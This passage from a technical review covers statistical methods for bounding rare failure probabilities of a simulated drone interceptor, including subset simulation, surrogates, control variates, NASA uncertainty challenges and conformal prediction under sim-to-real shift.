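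Only fixed unknowns belong in the outer loop. *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* (Jyrkama and Pandey, 2015) considers a nuclear pipe that leaks once a crack has started and grown through its wall. The starting time and the growth rate both vary by chance, with known distributions, and the probability of a leak within 60 years is 0.96. Moving the growth rate to the outer loop would give a range of probabilities, but that range would show how sensitive leaks are to the growth rate, not how uncertain the 0.96 is. Similarly, putting the time of day in the interceptor's outer loop would give a range of 1 to 11 in 10,000, although the overall probability is 2 in 10,000. Jyrkama and Pandey conclude that the spread from nested simulation is unrelated to confidence in the failure probability. That seems too strong when the outer loop contains a fixed unknown, such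 as the sensor's noise, because the failure probability then depends on a value that nobody knows.

### Errors at the two ends

Randomly chosen outer values rarely include the worst combination. With four unknown parameters, the chance that one draw puts all four in the worst tenth of their intervals is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 draws have about a 10% chance of including such a case. Crespo, Giesy and Kenny (2012), in *A Unifying Framework to Uncertainty Quantification of Polynomial Systems*, warn that nested simulation takes so much computation that analysts often use too few outer values and report too narrow a range.

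Noise in the inner loop has the opposite effect and widens the computed range. Suppose the interceptor's failure probability is 2 in 10,000 whatever the outer values are, so that the true range is a single point. With 500,000 runs in each inner loop, the lowest and highest of 1,000 estimates would typically be about 1.4 and 2.7 in 10,000. With 10,000 runs in each, they would be zero and about 8 in 10,000. Analysts cannot rely on the two errors to cancel, because the size of this one depends on the inner loop, while the size of the other depends mostly on the outer loop.

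One remedy is to reuse the same random draws for every outer value. Each set of parameters is then tested against the same simulated gulls and wind, so no set looks safer just because it got easier draws. Könecke, Schneider and Hanss (2025) fixed 1,000 random seeds for this reason in *Sampling-Based Possibility Theory for Engineering Analysis Under Uncertainty*. The shared draws may still be unusually easy or hard, so analysts should finish by running new draws at the worst values they have found.

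### Making failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the inner loop by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If analysts draw conditions from a density $h(x)$ instead of the real density $f(x)$, the estimate is

$$P_f\approx\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} I_k\,\frac{f(x_k)}{h(x_k)}$$

where $I_k$ is 1 if run $k$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. For example, the interceptor's simulated likeness scores average 44.6, and it fires at 80. If analysts could draw scores from the same normal distribution centred on 80, half the draws would be failures, each with a weight below 0.002. They would need about 400 draws for a 10% error, instead of 500,000.

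But the score is an output of the simulator, so analysts can only choose conditions that tend to raise it, and knowing roughly which conditions do so helps little. In the earlier example, 11 of 20 failures occurred at dusk, which made up a tenth of the runs. Giving dusk half of the runs would reduce the number of runs needed by only 8%. A bad choice of $h$ can also hide failures. If $h$ almost never produces fog, the runs may contain no failures in fog, and the estimate will be too low even though its calculated error looks small.

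Subset simulation approaches failure in stages, so analysts do not need to know in advance which conditions are dangerous. They start with 1,000 ordinary runs and keep the 100 that came closest to failure. For the interceptor, these would have scores above about 57. The analysts then make small random changes to the conditions in these runs and simulate them again. They reject any change that takes the score below 57, and they accept changes towards less common conditions less often. This produces a new set of 1,000 engagements, all with scores above 57, and the highest 100 of these have scores above about 68. The next stage reaches about 75.5. About a fifth of engagements above that level reach 80, so the failure probability is

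$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.2=0.0002$$

The whole procedure takes about 3,700 runs, whereas the same number of ordinary runs would contain less than one failure on average. The estimate's relative error would be about 18% if all the runs were independent, but it is larger in practice because each new engagement resembles the one it came from. Estimating a failure rate ten times lower takes only about 900 more runs.

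The method works when near misses lead the search towards failures. If most near misses involve gulls, the search may concentrate on gulls and miss a rare failure that involves some other object. The scores also can't guide the search to a software fault that makes the interceptor fire if they give no warning of it.

### One set of runs for every outer value

Some unknowns affect only how often conditions occur, not what the interceptor does in them. Analysts can then change the weights instead of running the simulator again. Suppose they simulated 100,000 engagements with 10% of them at dusk, but the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. At 20%, each of the 11 dusk failures counts twice and each of the other nine counts 0.89 times, which gives 30 failures in 100,000. At 5%, the same calculation gives 15. The failure bounds are therefore 1.5 and 3 in 10,000, and the analysts have not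 needed a single extra run. The general formula is the one for importance sampling, with the unknown $\theta$ included:

$$P_f(\theta)\approx\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} I_k\,\frac{f(x_k\mid\theta)}{h(x_k)}$$

The weights become erratic when many inputs change at once. If analysts move the mean of one normally distributed input by half a standard deviation, then by a common measure 100,000 reweighted runs are worth about 78,000 ordinary ones. If they move the means of 20 such inputs by that much each, the runs are worth fewer than 700.

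In *Generalization of non-intrusive imprecise stochastic simulation for mixed uncertain variables*, Song, Wei and colleagues write the failure probability as an average plus the separate effect of each unknown and the effects of pairs. They estimate all of these from one set of runs. Each effect requires reweighting for only one or two unknowns, rather than all of them at once. They then check how much of the variation these effects explain, to see how much they have left out.

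Their method also covers unknowns that change the simulator's behaviour, such as the strength of glare. They draw a value $y$ for the unknown at random in every run, from a density $q(y)$, and look at which values are common among the failures. By Bayes' rule,

$$P_f(y)=P_{f,0}\,\frac{q(y\mid\text{failure})}{q(y)}$$

where $P_{f,0}$ is the failure probability averaged over all the unknowns. If the strongest tenth of glare values accounts for a third of the failures, the failure probability there is about 3.3 times the average.

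On a small test problem, Song and colleagues ran this method with three different choices of $q$ and 100,000 runs for each. The lower bounds were 0.036 to 0.039 and the upper bounds 0.102 to 0.113, all within about 10% of the values from numerical integration, 0.035 and 0.110. But failures were common in this test. At a failure rate of 2 in 10,000, the same number of runs would contain only about 20 failures to reweight, and they recommend adding subset simulation for such cases.

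Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* that reweighting methods of this kind do not suit distribution-free probability boxes, and that a related method loses accuracy when the input distributions change a lot.

### Searching for the worst values

Analysts who want only the two bounds can search for them directly instead of covering the whole outer range. They need no search if the failure probability always rises or always falls with each parameter, because its extremes then lie at the ends of the intervals. In the strength-and-load example, two evaluations give the exact bounds that a million random samples only approached. This shortcut fails if the worst value lies inside an interval, for example when an interceptor fires at a friendly quadcopter only if the interceptor's sensor biases fall within a narrow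 range.

Otherwise, analysts can use an optimiser, such as a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising sets of values. An optimiser usually needs fewer outer values than random sampling, but it can settle on a local peak and miss a higher one. Crespo, Giesy and Kenny therefore developed a method with guaranteed bounds for simulators that are polynomials. They rewrite the polynomial in a form whose smallest and largest coefficients bound its values over a block of conditions. For example, the margin $1-3u+3u^2$ has coefficients 1, −0.5 and 1 for $u$ between 0 and 1, and because one is negative, analysts cannot yet rule out a failure. If they split the interval in half, every coefficient is at least 0.25, which proves that the margin is always positive. Repeated splitting can make the bounds as tight as the analysts like. But few simulators of weapons are polynomials,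 and Crespo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can handle only a moderate number of uncertainties.

*Estimation of Imprecise Failure Probabilities Using an Augmented First-Order Reliability Method* (Valdebenito, Yuan and Faes, 2023) replaces most of the search with a formula for both bounds. The method temporarily treats the unknown parameters as random, finds the most likely combination of conditions and parameters that causes failure, and approximates the edge of the failure region there by a flat surface. The formula follows from this approximation, which can be poor if the edge curves sharply or there are several separate failure regions.

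For distribution-free boxes, the loops run in the opposite order, with a search inside every random draw. Zhang and Beer, in *Interval quasi-Monte Carlo method for reliability assessment with imprecise probability*, reduce the number of draws by spacing them more evenly than chance would. In their test on a steel frame, where the bounds on the failure probability were 0.012 and 0.029, even spacing roughly halved the sampling error of both bounds with about 3,000 draws. They say the method reduces computation at least tenfold, but these results suggest three- to fivefold.

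In the other example, a truss under wind load, the choice of box mattered far more than the choice of draws. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov band around 30 years of wind data gave a failure probability between 0 and 0.25. Assuming the shape of the distribution and leaving only its mean uncertain narrowed the range to between 0.012 and 0.027. Cutting off the band at 199 kilonewtons, the highest recorded load, instead of 220 reduced the upper bound from 0.246 to 0.029.

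### NASA's challenges

NASA has tested such methods by giving the same problem to many teams. Its first challenge concerned the control system of a scaled, remotely operated twin-jet aircraft. The problem had 21 uncertain inputs, 17 of them at least partly epistemic, and eight ways to fail. Teams had to calibrate the inputs, calculate the range of failure probabilities, and choose four inputs for NASA to give them better information about. They then recalculated the range and redesigned the controller.

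NASA invited more than 100 experts, and eleven groups took part. Crespo (2016), in *The NASA Langley UQ Challenge*, reports that their results varied considerably. The teams even disagreed about which four inputs mattered most, and early choices affected every later step. Teams used between 100 and 10,000 runs in their inner loops. Some used so few that they missed a whole cluster of bad outcomes, which made their range for the system's average performance look better than it was. Crespo advises teams to check that their results stop changing as they add runs, and warns that a smaller range is not necessarily a better one.

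Approximate Bayesian computation tries many parameter values and keeps those whose simulated outputs resemble the data. Crespo rated it about 100 times better for calibration than other Bayesian methods, apparently because it needed less computing.

Song and colleagues later applied their reweighting method to a slightly easier version of the problem, with narrower intervals for three of the inputs. From 50,000 runs, they obtained failure bounds of 0.122 and 0.312. A distribution-free calculation on a 48-core computer gave 0.055 and 0.337. They cite the fact that this wider range contains theirs as confirmation of their result, but this is weak evidence, because a range that was too narrow would also fit inside. Researchers still use the problem as a benchmark, for example in *A Bayesian Model Updating Framework for Systems Under Hybrid Uncertainties* (2026).

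*The NASA and DNV Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Agrell, Crespo and colleagues, 2025) describes another challenge, which NASA and DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company, set in 2025. Teams received a simulator with two inputs that varied by chance, three fixed unknowns and three controls. They could also request ten sets of 100 observations from a "real" system, which was itself synthetic. They had to estimate the unknowns and then choose controls for several goals. One goal was to get the best performance while keeping the failure probability at or below 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, for every value of the unknowns that they had not ruled out.

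Three teams reached very different conclusions about the unknowns, each of which lay between 0 and 1. Manque, Fritsch and colleagues tried two ways of calibrating the simulator (*Taking on the NASA and DNV Challenge 2025*, 2025). Chopard, Åstrand and Dimitrov used approximate Bayesian computation (*Tackling the NASA and DNV 2025 UQ challenge*, 2025). Könecke, Schneider and Hanss used a deliberately cautious method based on possibility theory.

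| Team and result | Unknown 1 | Unknown 2 | Unknown 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manque and colleagues, optimisation, 95% intervals | 0.32–0.34 | 0.62–0.64 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Manque and colleagues, sequential updating, best estimate | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Könecke and colleagues, best estimate | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Chopard and colleagues, final range | 0.00–0.94 | 0.00–0.97 | 0.03–0.98 |

The intervals in the top row cover about 1 in 60,000 of the possible combinations, while those in the bottom row cover 86%. Chopard and colleagues kept the best 40 of 400 candidate values on each of two measures of fit. Forty random values would typically span 0.02 to 0.98, so their final range ruled out almost nothing. They had good reason to be cautious, because when they tested their method on invented systems with known answers, its estimates of the third unknown were no better than guesses.

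Much of the difference probably came from what the teams compared. Manque and colleagues noticed that three of the outputs always rose and fell in proportion and that the fixed unknowns affected the proportions. Their sequential method used this directly. Chopard and colleagues mainly compared how much the outputs varied, which depended little on the unknowns. But the narrowest intervals may be too narrow, since two of them exclude the same team's best estimates from sequential updating.

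Könecke and colleagues found that evaluating one set of controls in full would take more than 100 days of processor time, so they used a surrogate, a fast approximation of the simulator. For the baseline controls, their 95% prediction interval for one output reached 1,036, above the failure threshold of 1,000, so they could not rule out a failure probability of 5%.

Manque and colleagues used subset simulation at 100 sets of values for the unknowns. For their safest controls, the failure probability ranged from 3 in a trillion to 1.4 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 34 trillion runs to estimate the lower figure to within 10%. Even with subset simulation, that figure depends on the extreme tails of distributions that the team fitted to about 300 observations. For their best-performing controls, the highest failure probability was 7.4 in 10,000, which met the limit of 1 in 1,000.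 With only 100 sets of values, the search could easily have missed one with a failure probability a third higher, nearly at the limit.

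## What error do cheaper simulators and surrogates add?

Even subset simulation takes thousands of runs for each set of parameter values. When one run takes minutes or hours, analysts often use a faster model, such as a simpler simulator or a surrogate fitted to the slow simulator's outputs. They can replace the slow simulator with the faster model, or keep the slow simulator and use the faster model to choose which engagements to run or to reduce the random error in the estimate. Only replacement necessarily adds the faster model's error to the estimated failure rate, but the other two uses can also add it if done carelessly.

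### Accurate on average, wrong about failures

Suppose the interceptor's simulator gives a failure probability of 2 in 10,000, and a surrogate predicts every safe engagement correctly but only half of the failures. The surrogate is wrong in 1 of 10,000 engagements, which makes it 99.99% accurate, but it halves the estimated failure rate. A program that always predicted "no failure" would be 99.98% accurate. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) warns that replacing the high-fidelity model makes the final result less accurate by an amount that is "typically unknown".

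Surrogates that predict likeness scores can make the same mistake, because fitting them to minimise average squared error smooths out the extremes. If a surrogate explains 90% of the variance in the scores, its predictions have a standard deviation of 9.5 points, compared with 10 for the simulator's scores. The firing threshold is then 3.73 standard deviations above the mean, up from 3.54. If the predictions are normally distributed, this also halves the estimated failure probability.

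Even small errors in a surrogate's scores can distort the failure rate if many engagements come close to failure. Suppose 1 in 100 engagements scored 79.9, just below the failure threshold of 80. A surrogate whose scores were never off by more than 0.2 points could count all of them as failures. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (2015) cites a proof that a failure rate computed from a surrogate alone can be wrong however accurate the surrogate is.

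### Choosing where to run the expensive simulator

Analysts can remove this error by running the full simulator when the surrogate's prediction is close to the threshold. If the surrogate is never wrong by more than 3 points, they need to check only predictions between 77 and 83, about 270 of every 500,000 engagements. If it can be wrong by 20 points, they need to check about 31,000. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) notes that an iterative version of this method can end up resembling ordinary simulation if too many engagements need checking. The harder problem is that analysts can't know the surrogate's largest error without running the full simulator on every engagement.

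If analysts never check the engagements that the surrogate classifies as safe, they leave out the failures it misses and underestimate the failure rate. They can prevent this by also running a random tenth of those engagements in the full simulator and counting each failure they find there ten times. With the surrogate that misses half of the failures, screening 500,000 engagements this way takes about 50,000 full-simulator runs and gives a relative error of about 23%. The same number of full-simulator runs without screening would give 32%.

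Adaptive Gaussian-process methods, which engineers call active-learning Kriging, improve the surrogate as they add simulator runs. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) describes the usual steps. Analysts fit a Gaussian process to a dozen or more simulator runs, then use it to predict a margin $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, for each of a million or more other conditions. It is least clear whether the interceptor fails where $|\mu|/\sigma$ is smallest, so they run the simulator there and refit. Most new runs therefore fall near the failure boundary. In Yeh's tests, analysts stop adding runs once the expected number of misclassified conditions is at most 2% of the predicted failures. The final failure rate still comes from the surrogate.

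Like subset simulation, this method can miss a separate failure region. If the early runs find only failures that involve gulls, the method will place new runs near the boundary of that region. Elsewhere the Gaussian process has to extrapolate, and it may predict a large margin with a small standard deviation. The stopping rule uses the same standard deviations, so it will not reveal the mistake.

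Yeh measured how often this happens on problems with four separate failure regions and total failure probabilities of 2 to 4.5 in 1,000. Of 1,660 runs of various methods, 198 put at least one region's probability at less than half its true value, and all 198 underestimated the total. In 181 of them, the method used up its budget without passing the stopping test, which would at least warn an analyst. The other 17, which were 3.5% of all the runs that passed, estimated the total at between 38% and 89% of its true value.

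The method of choosing new runs mattered a great deal. One gradient-based search that added one run at a time left a region badly estimated in 59 of 60 attempts. Yeh recommends choosing runs from a large random sample of conditions and checking that the runs cover the whole space. The check is still needed with such a sample, because 13 of the 17 misleading passes came from methods that chose from one.

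*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that includes exploration. Each round adds one run where the surrogate is most uncertain, one near the predicted failure boundary and one inside the predicted failure region. The paper applies the method to a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. On a test problem designed to resemble the runway detector, ordinary simulation produced no estimate within about 250,000 runs, while the method mapped the failure region with 999. But the runway problem had only two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. An interceptor's simulator may have dozens, and a thousand runs cannot explore that many thoroughly.

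### Two driving simulators that rarely agree on a failure

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, trained a classifier to predict whether a low-compute and a high-compute driving simulator would agree about a scenario. They ran a scenario in the low-compute simulator if agreement seemed likely, and in the high-compute one otherwise. In experiments on two automated driving systems, totalling more than 27,000 runs, the method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as searching with the high-compute simulator alone, with 31% fewer high-compute runs.

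This is a good result for finding failures, but low-fidelity simulators like these should not be used to estimate a failure rate. The low- and high-fidelity simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly always because the scenario passed in both. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. When another car cut in front, about 3,700 runs chosen with the low-fidelity simulator alone produced no failure that the high-fidelity simulator confirmed, while a search with the high-fidelity simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 runs. One likely reason is that the low-fidelity simulator gave the driving system the true positions of obstacles, so it could not reproduce perception errors.

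Sorokin and colleagues also reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the cheaper simulator, this time using the more expensive one. In a test with a crossing pedestrian, 20% of them failed, and in a motorway test 16% did. The search targets dangerous scenarios, so these percentages would be lower in everyday driving, but a failure rate that counted those passes as safe would still be too low.

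### Using a cheap model to reduce random error

A control variate is a cheap quantity that varies together with an expensive one and helps to estimate its average. Analysts run $n$ engagements in both models and a further $k$ in the cheap model only. Let $I_i$ be 1 if engagement $i$ ends in failure in the expensive simulator and 0 otherwise, and let $J_i$ be the same for the cheap model. With $J'_j$ for the extra cheap runs, the estimate is

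$$\hat P_f=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I_i-\beta J_i\right)+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}J'_j$$

The two terms with $\beta$ cancel on average, so errors in the surrogate do not bias the result. For example, suppose that 100,000 engagements run in both models include 20 failures, of which the surrogate predicts 8. In ten million further runs, the surrogate predicts an average of 10 failures per 100,000, so the original 100,000 engagements were probably a little easier than usual. With $\beta=1$, which is close to the best value here, the estimate rises from 20 to 22 failures per 100,000.

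If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results and $\beta$ has its best value, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(I)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

With many extra surrogate runs, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its value without the surrogate. When failures are rare, $\rho^2$ is approximately the share of failures that the surrogate predicts times the share of its predicted failures that are real. The surrogate that misses half of the failures has a $\rho$ of about 0.71, so it halves the variance. The analysts would still need about 250,000 runs of the full simulator for a relative error of 10%, compared with 500,000 without the surrogate.

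| Surrogate | Accuracy | Failure rate if used alone, per 10,000 | Largest cut in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses half of the failures | 99.99% | 1 | 50% |
| Finds every failure, with one false alarm for each | 99.98% | 4 | 50% |
| Misses half, with as many false alarms as misses | 99.98% | 2 | 25% |
| Finds every failure, with nine false alarms for each | 99.82% | 20 | 10% |

The surrogate in the third row gives the right failure rate only because its errors happen to cancel. The surrogate in the last row has the lowest accuracy and the worst estimate of the failure rate, but it would be the best for screening. Analysts could find every real failure by running the full simulator on only the 1,000 or so engagements in every 500,000 that this surrogate marks as failures.

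The cheap model must also be much faster. Peherstorfer and colleagues compare estimates that use the same total computing time. If one cheap run costs a fraction $w$ of an expensive one, the variance changes by a factor of

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\sqrt{w\rho^2}\right)^2$$

With a $\rho$ of 0.71, a surrogate 100 times faster reduces the variance by about 40%. A surrogate less than about six times faster makes the estimate worse. The faster driving simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the slower ones.

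Even when a surrogate's scores correlate highly with the simulator's, their failures may not. Suppose both sets of scores follow the same normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. At the interceptor's threshold, the surrogate reproduces only about 38% of the simulator's failures, and using it reduces the variance of the estimated failure rate by only 15%.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this method with real driving as the expensive model. It had data from 138 real drives through intersections, a simulated reconstruction of each, and 781 further simulated drives. For the average closest distance to another vehicle, simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995, and the method cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Matching this with real driving alone would have taken 807 drives. The number of simulated drives was the main limit, since even a perfect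 correlation would have cut the variance by only 85%.

The method achieved much less on a four-legged robot. With 200 paired trials and 400 further simulations, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used some of the pairs to learn a mapping from simulated to real errors, which raised the reduction to about 6%. That is equivalent to running about 6% more real trials. Luo and colleagues report 38%, but their figure doesn't count the trials used to learn the mapping. Both experiments estimated averages, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, extreme outcomes to future work.

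### Carrying surrogate error into the failure bounds

Analysts who have to rely on a surrogate can at least report how much its error could affect the estimated failure probability. *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* (2023) derives an interval for that probability from the Gaussian process's own uncertainty. If the simulator runs have missed a failure region, the Gaussian process can understate its uncertainty, which makes the interval too narrow.

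An interval predictor model gives a lower and an upper margin for every condition, so it requires fewer assumptions. Analysts fit the narrowest band that contains all the training runs, then use it to simulate many engagements. As with a distribution-free box, they count all possible failures towards the upper bound on the failure rate and only certain failures towards the lower bound. Since new runs may fall outside the band, they also calculate, at a chosen confidence level, a limit on how often this happens and add it to the upper bound.

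*Uncertainty Modelling for Scarce and Imprecise Data in Engineering Applications* (Sadeghi, 2020) tested this on a function with two inputs. The upper bound always held, but with 1,000 training runs it became very loose once the true failure probability fell below about 1 in 100. The amount added to the bound depends on the number of training runs, not on how rare failures are. Even in the best case, when all 1,000 runs fall inside the band, they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 new runs will fall outside it. The interceptor's analysts would need at least 3,000 training runs to bring this addition alone below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, and more if the band must be flexible enough to follow a complicated simulator.

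Sadeghi also extends the method to probability boxes by fitting the band while the fixed unknowns vary within their intervals. The band then covers both surrogate error and ignorance about the parameters, and it gives both failure bounds without a separate search for the worst parameters. But the result does not show how much a better surrogate would narrow the range between those bounds.

Other ways of predicting intervals also need checking. In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), one type of network trained on 50 or 100 examples gave intervals that were too narrow, which could make a weapon look safer than it is. Two other types gave intervals that were too wide, which would not have that effect.

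Knowledge of the physics can give better bounds than a fitted band. If making any input worse always reduces the margin, one failed run proves that all worse conditions fail too, and one safe run proves that all milder conditions are safe. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) gives an example in which 200 runs produced an upper bound of 2 in 10,000 for a true probability of 1 in 10,000. With six inputs and 300 runs, the upper bound was 12 times the true value of 1 in 1,000. Recognition software is unlikely to meet this condition, since a slightly larger or brighter gull may look either more or less like a drone.

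In *Imprecise probabilistic subset simulation for rigorous bounding of the failure probability*, Nikolov and Hristov consider simulators that report a distribution for their own numerical error. An earlier version of subset simulation for such models assumed that the errors in different runs were independent. Nikolov and Hristov replace this assumption with Fréchet bounds, which give a probability box for the failure probability. On a simple test function with a failure probability of about 6.6 in 1,000, they repeated the calculation 100 times at one level of numerical error. Their 95% range contained the reference value 51 times, compared with fewer than 10 for the earlier method. This is a large improvement, but the range is still far too narrow, since it missed the reference value about half the time. They suspect the cause is the random sampling inherited from the earlier method, which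 shifts the whole box from one repeat to the next.

### Matching the simulator is not matching reality

All the surrogate methods above measure error against the full simulator. Even a perfect surrogate would reproduce that simulator's mistakes, such as omitting the friendly quadcopter from its library, so analysts must widen the range separately to account for model discrepancy. Likewise, the "validated" failures that Sorokin and colleagues count occurred in the full simulator, and Moss and colleagues tested their runway detector on images from a flight simulator.

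Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by using real drives as the expensive model. The interceptor's testers could do the same by rebuilding each of their 30 live trials in the simulator. If live and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.9, many extra simulated runs would reduce the standard error of the average live score from 1.8 to 0.8 points. The method would not help with the failure rate, because none of the live trials ended in failure and almost certainly none of their simulated copies would. Every $I_i$ and $J_i$ would then be zero. With $\beta=1$, the formula would return the simulator's own 2 in 10,000, and the variance calculated from the trials would make that estimate look almost exact.

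## Can distribution-free statistics bound the gap between simulation and reality?

Some statistical methods combine live and simulated results without assuming that the simulator is accurate. Statisticians call them distribution-free because they also assume nothing about the shape of the distributions involved. These methods can reduce the number of live trials needed when failures are common, but if failures are rare, testers need about as many live trials as they would without a simulator, unless they assume a limit on how far the simulator can be from reality.

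### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose the interceptor's testers rebuild each of their 30 live trials in the simulator and subtract the simulated likeness score from the live one. They take the 28th smallest of these 30 gaps, called calibration scores, as their limit. If it is 12 points, they predict that the live score in the next engagement will be at most 12 points above the simulated one.

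This prediction has at least a 90% chance of being right. If the next engagement comes from the same population as the trials, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 28/31 chance, or 90.3%, of being among the lowest 28. In general, with $n$ calibration scores and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the limit $\tau$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. If there are no ties, the next score $s_{n+1}$ satisfies

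$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\Pr\{s_{n+1}\le\tau\}\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that every order of the 31 gaps is equally likely. The limit is therefore valid even if the simulator is badly wrong, although the gaps will then be large and the limit loose. But the 90% is an average over all engagements, so the limit might fail much more often at dusk.

With 30 trials, the most cautious bound on the gap is the largest one observed, and the next engagement has a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 takes 999 trials. Even then, 1 in 1,000 is an average over all the sets of trials that the testers might have run, and in 37% of those sets the chance is higher.

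### Calibrating on simulated data

If testers calibrate on simulated engagements instead of live ones, the guarantee applies only to the next simulated engagement, because real engagements are not exchangeable with simulated ones. Testers may be tempted to do this because a simulator can supply any number of calibration scores.

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, tested a neural network that works out a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture by locating 11 points on it. Conformal prediction draws a disc around each estimated point, and for 90% of pictures the discs should contain all 11 true points. Discs calibrated on rendered pictures contained all 11 in only 80.4% of real photographs of a mock-up in diffuse light, and 66.0% of those under a direct lamp. In some of the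 misses, no position of the spacecraft fitted all the discs, which warns the operator. But for 8% of the photographs in diffuse light and 18% of those under the lamp, the method gave a plausible set of positions that did not include the true one.

Chenni and colleagues then used image-translation software to make the rendered calibration pictures look like the photographs, which raised the coverage to between 92% and 94%. In their example photographs, the typical disc became eight to ten times wider. The coverage hardly depended on the target. In diffuse light it was 92.1% for a 70% target and 94.5% for a 95% target. A weapon's owner would care most about severe failures, and Chenni and colleagues suggest that the network fails severely on a small share of photographs and that none of their limits was high enough to cover these.

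Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the calibration scores and the real ones, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. But nobody can measure this distance without labelled real pictures, which the method was meant to replace.

### Reweighting for different conditions

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift, a kind of mismatch in which some conditions become more common but the results under any given conditions stay the same. Each calibration score gets a weight $w(x)$, which is how many times more common its conditions $x$ are in real use than in the calibration data. If conditions that produce large errors are more common in real use, those errors count for more and the limit rises. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues,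 2019) tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aerofoils. Changing the mix of conditions lowered the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals to 82.2%, and using the correct weights raised it to 90.8%.

Uneven weights make the data less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration scores is

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

For example, if 3 of the interceptor's 30 live trials took place at dusk, but half of its real engagements will happen at dusk, the 30 trials give about as much information as 11 trials run under real conditions. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one group of conditions is 21 times as common in use as in calibration. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were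 21 times smaller.

For simulated calibration data, the right weights are unknown. The airfield could estimate some of them by recording the light, the weather and passing objects with the interceptor switched off. But as *KMM-CP* (2026) states, the method assumes that every condition in real use could also have occurred in calibration. The friendly quadcopter missing from the simulator's library never appears in the calibration data, so its weight would be infinite.

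The method also requires the same conditions to produce the same results in simulation as in reality, and a simulator with unrealistic glare doesn't meet this requirement. Weighting the conditions differently cannot correct this. The analysts would need to weight conditions and results together, and to calculate those weights they would already have to know how often the real interceptor fails.

*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) bounds the gap between simulation and reality for a new scenario, provided that the scenario comes from the same population as those tested in reality. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) bounds the gap for every state of a system, including untested ones, but assumes a limit on how fast the gap can change from one state to the next. That assumption is plausible for an aircraft's motion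 but much less so for recognition software, which may give different results for two nearly identical images.

### Correcting many simulated results with a few live ones

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average using the control-variate formula with $\beta=1$, with live trials in place of the high-fidelity simulator. Testers average many simulated results, then add the average of live result minus simulated result over a few scenarios that they run both ways.

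For example, suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of many thousands of simulated runs. In 60 paired scenarios, it succeeds 51 times in the simulator and 45 times in reality. The simulator overestimates success by 10 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 70%. The live trials alone would have given 75%, but the robot's 85% success rate in the simulated versions shows that these 60 scenarios were easier than usual.

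*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives confidence intervals for this estimate that need no assumptions about the quality of the predictions. A poor simulator makes the paired differences vary more, which widens the interval but leaves it valid.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) call the method SureSim and applied it to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*). They modelled about 120 real objects, each from a single photograph, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit. All three experiments used 60 pairs.

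| Robot software and test | Correlation of live and simulated scores | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task, tested on many objects | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| General-purpose, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

In the first experiment, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. In the second, the benefit levelled off after about 500 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired differences. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach for delicate handling tasks.

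Failures are common in these robot tests, so a few dozen trials contain many of them. An interval 0.16 wide is useful for a robot that often drops objects, but that width is 160 times the interceptor's failure-rate ceiling of 0.001.

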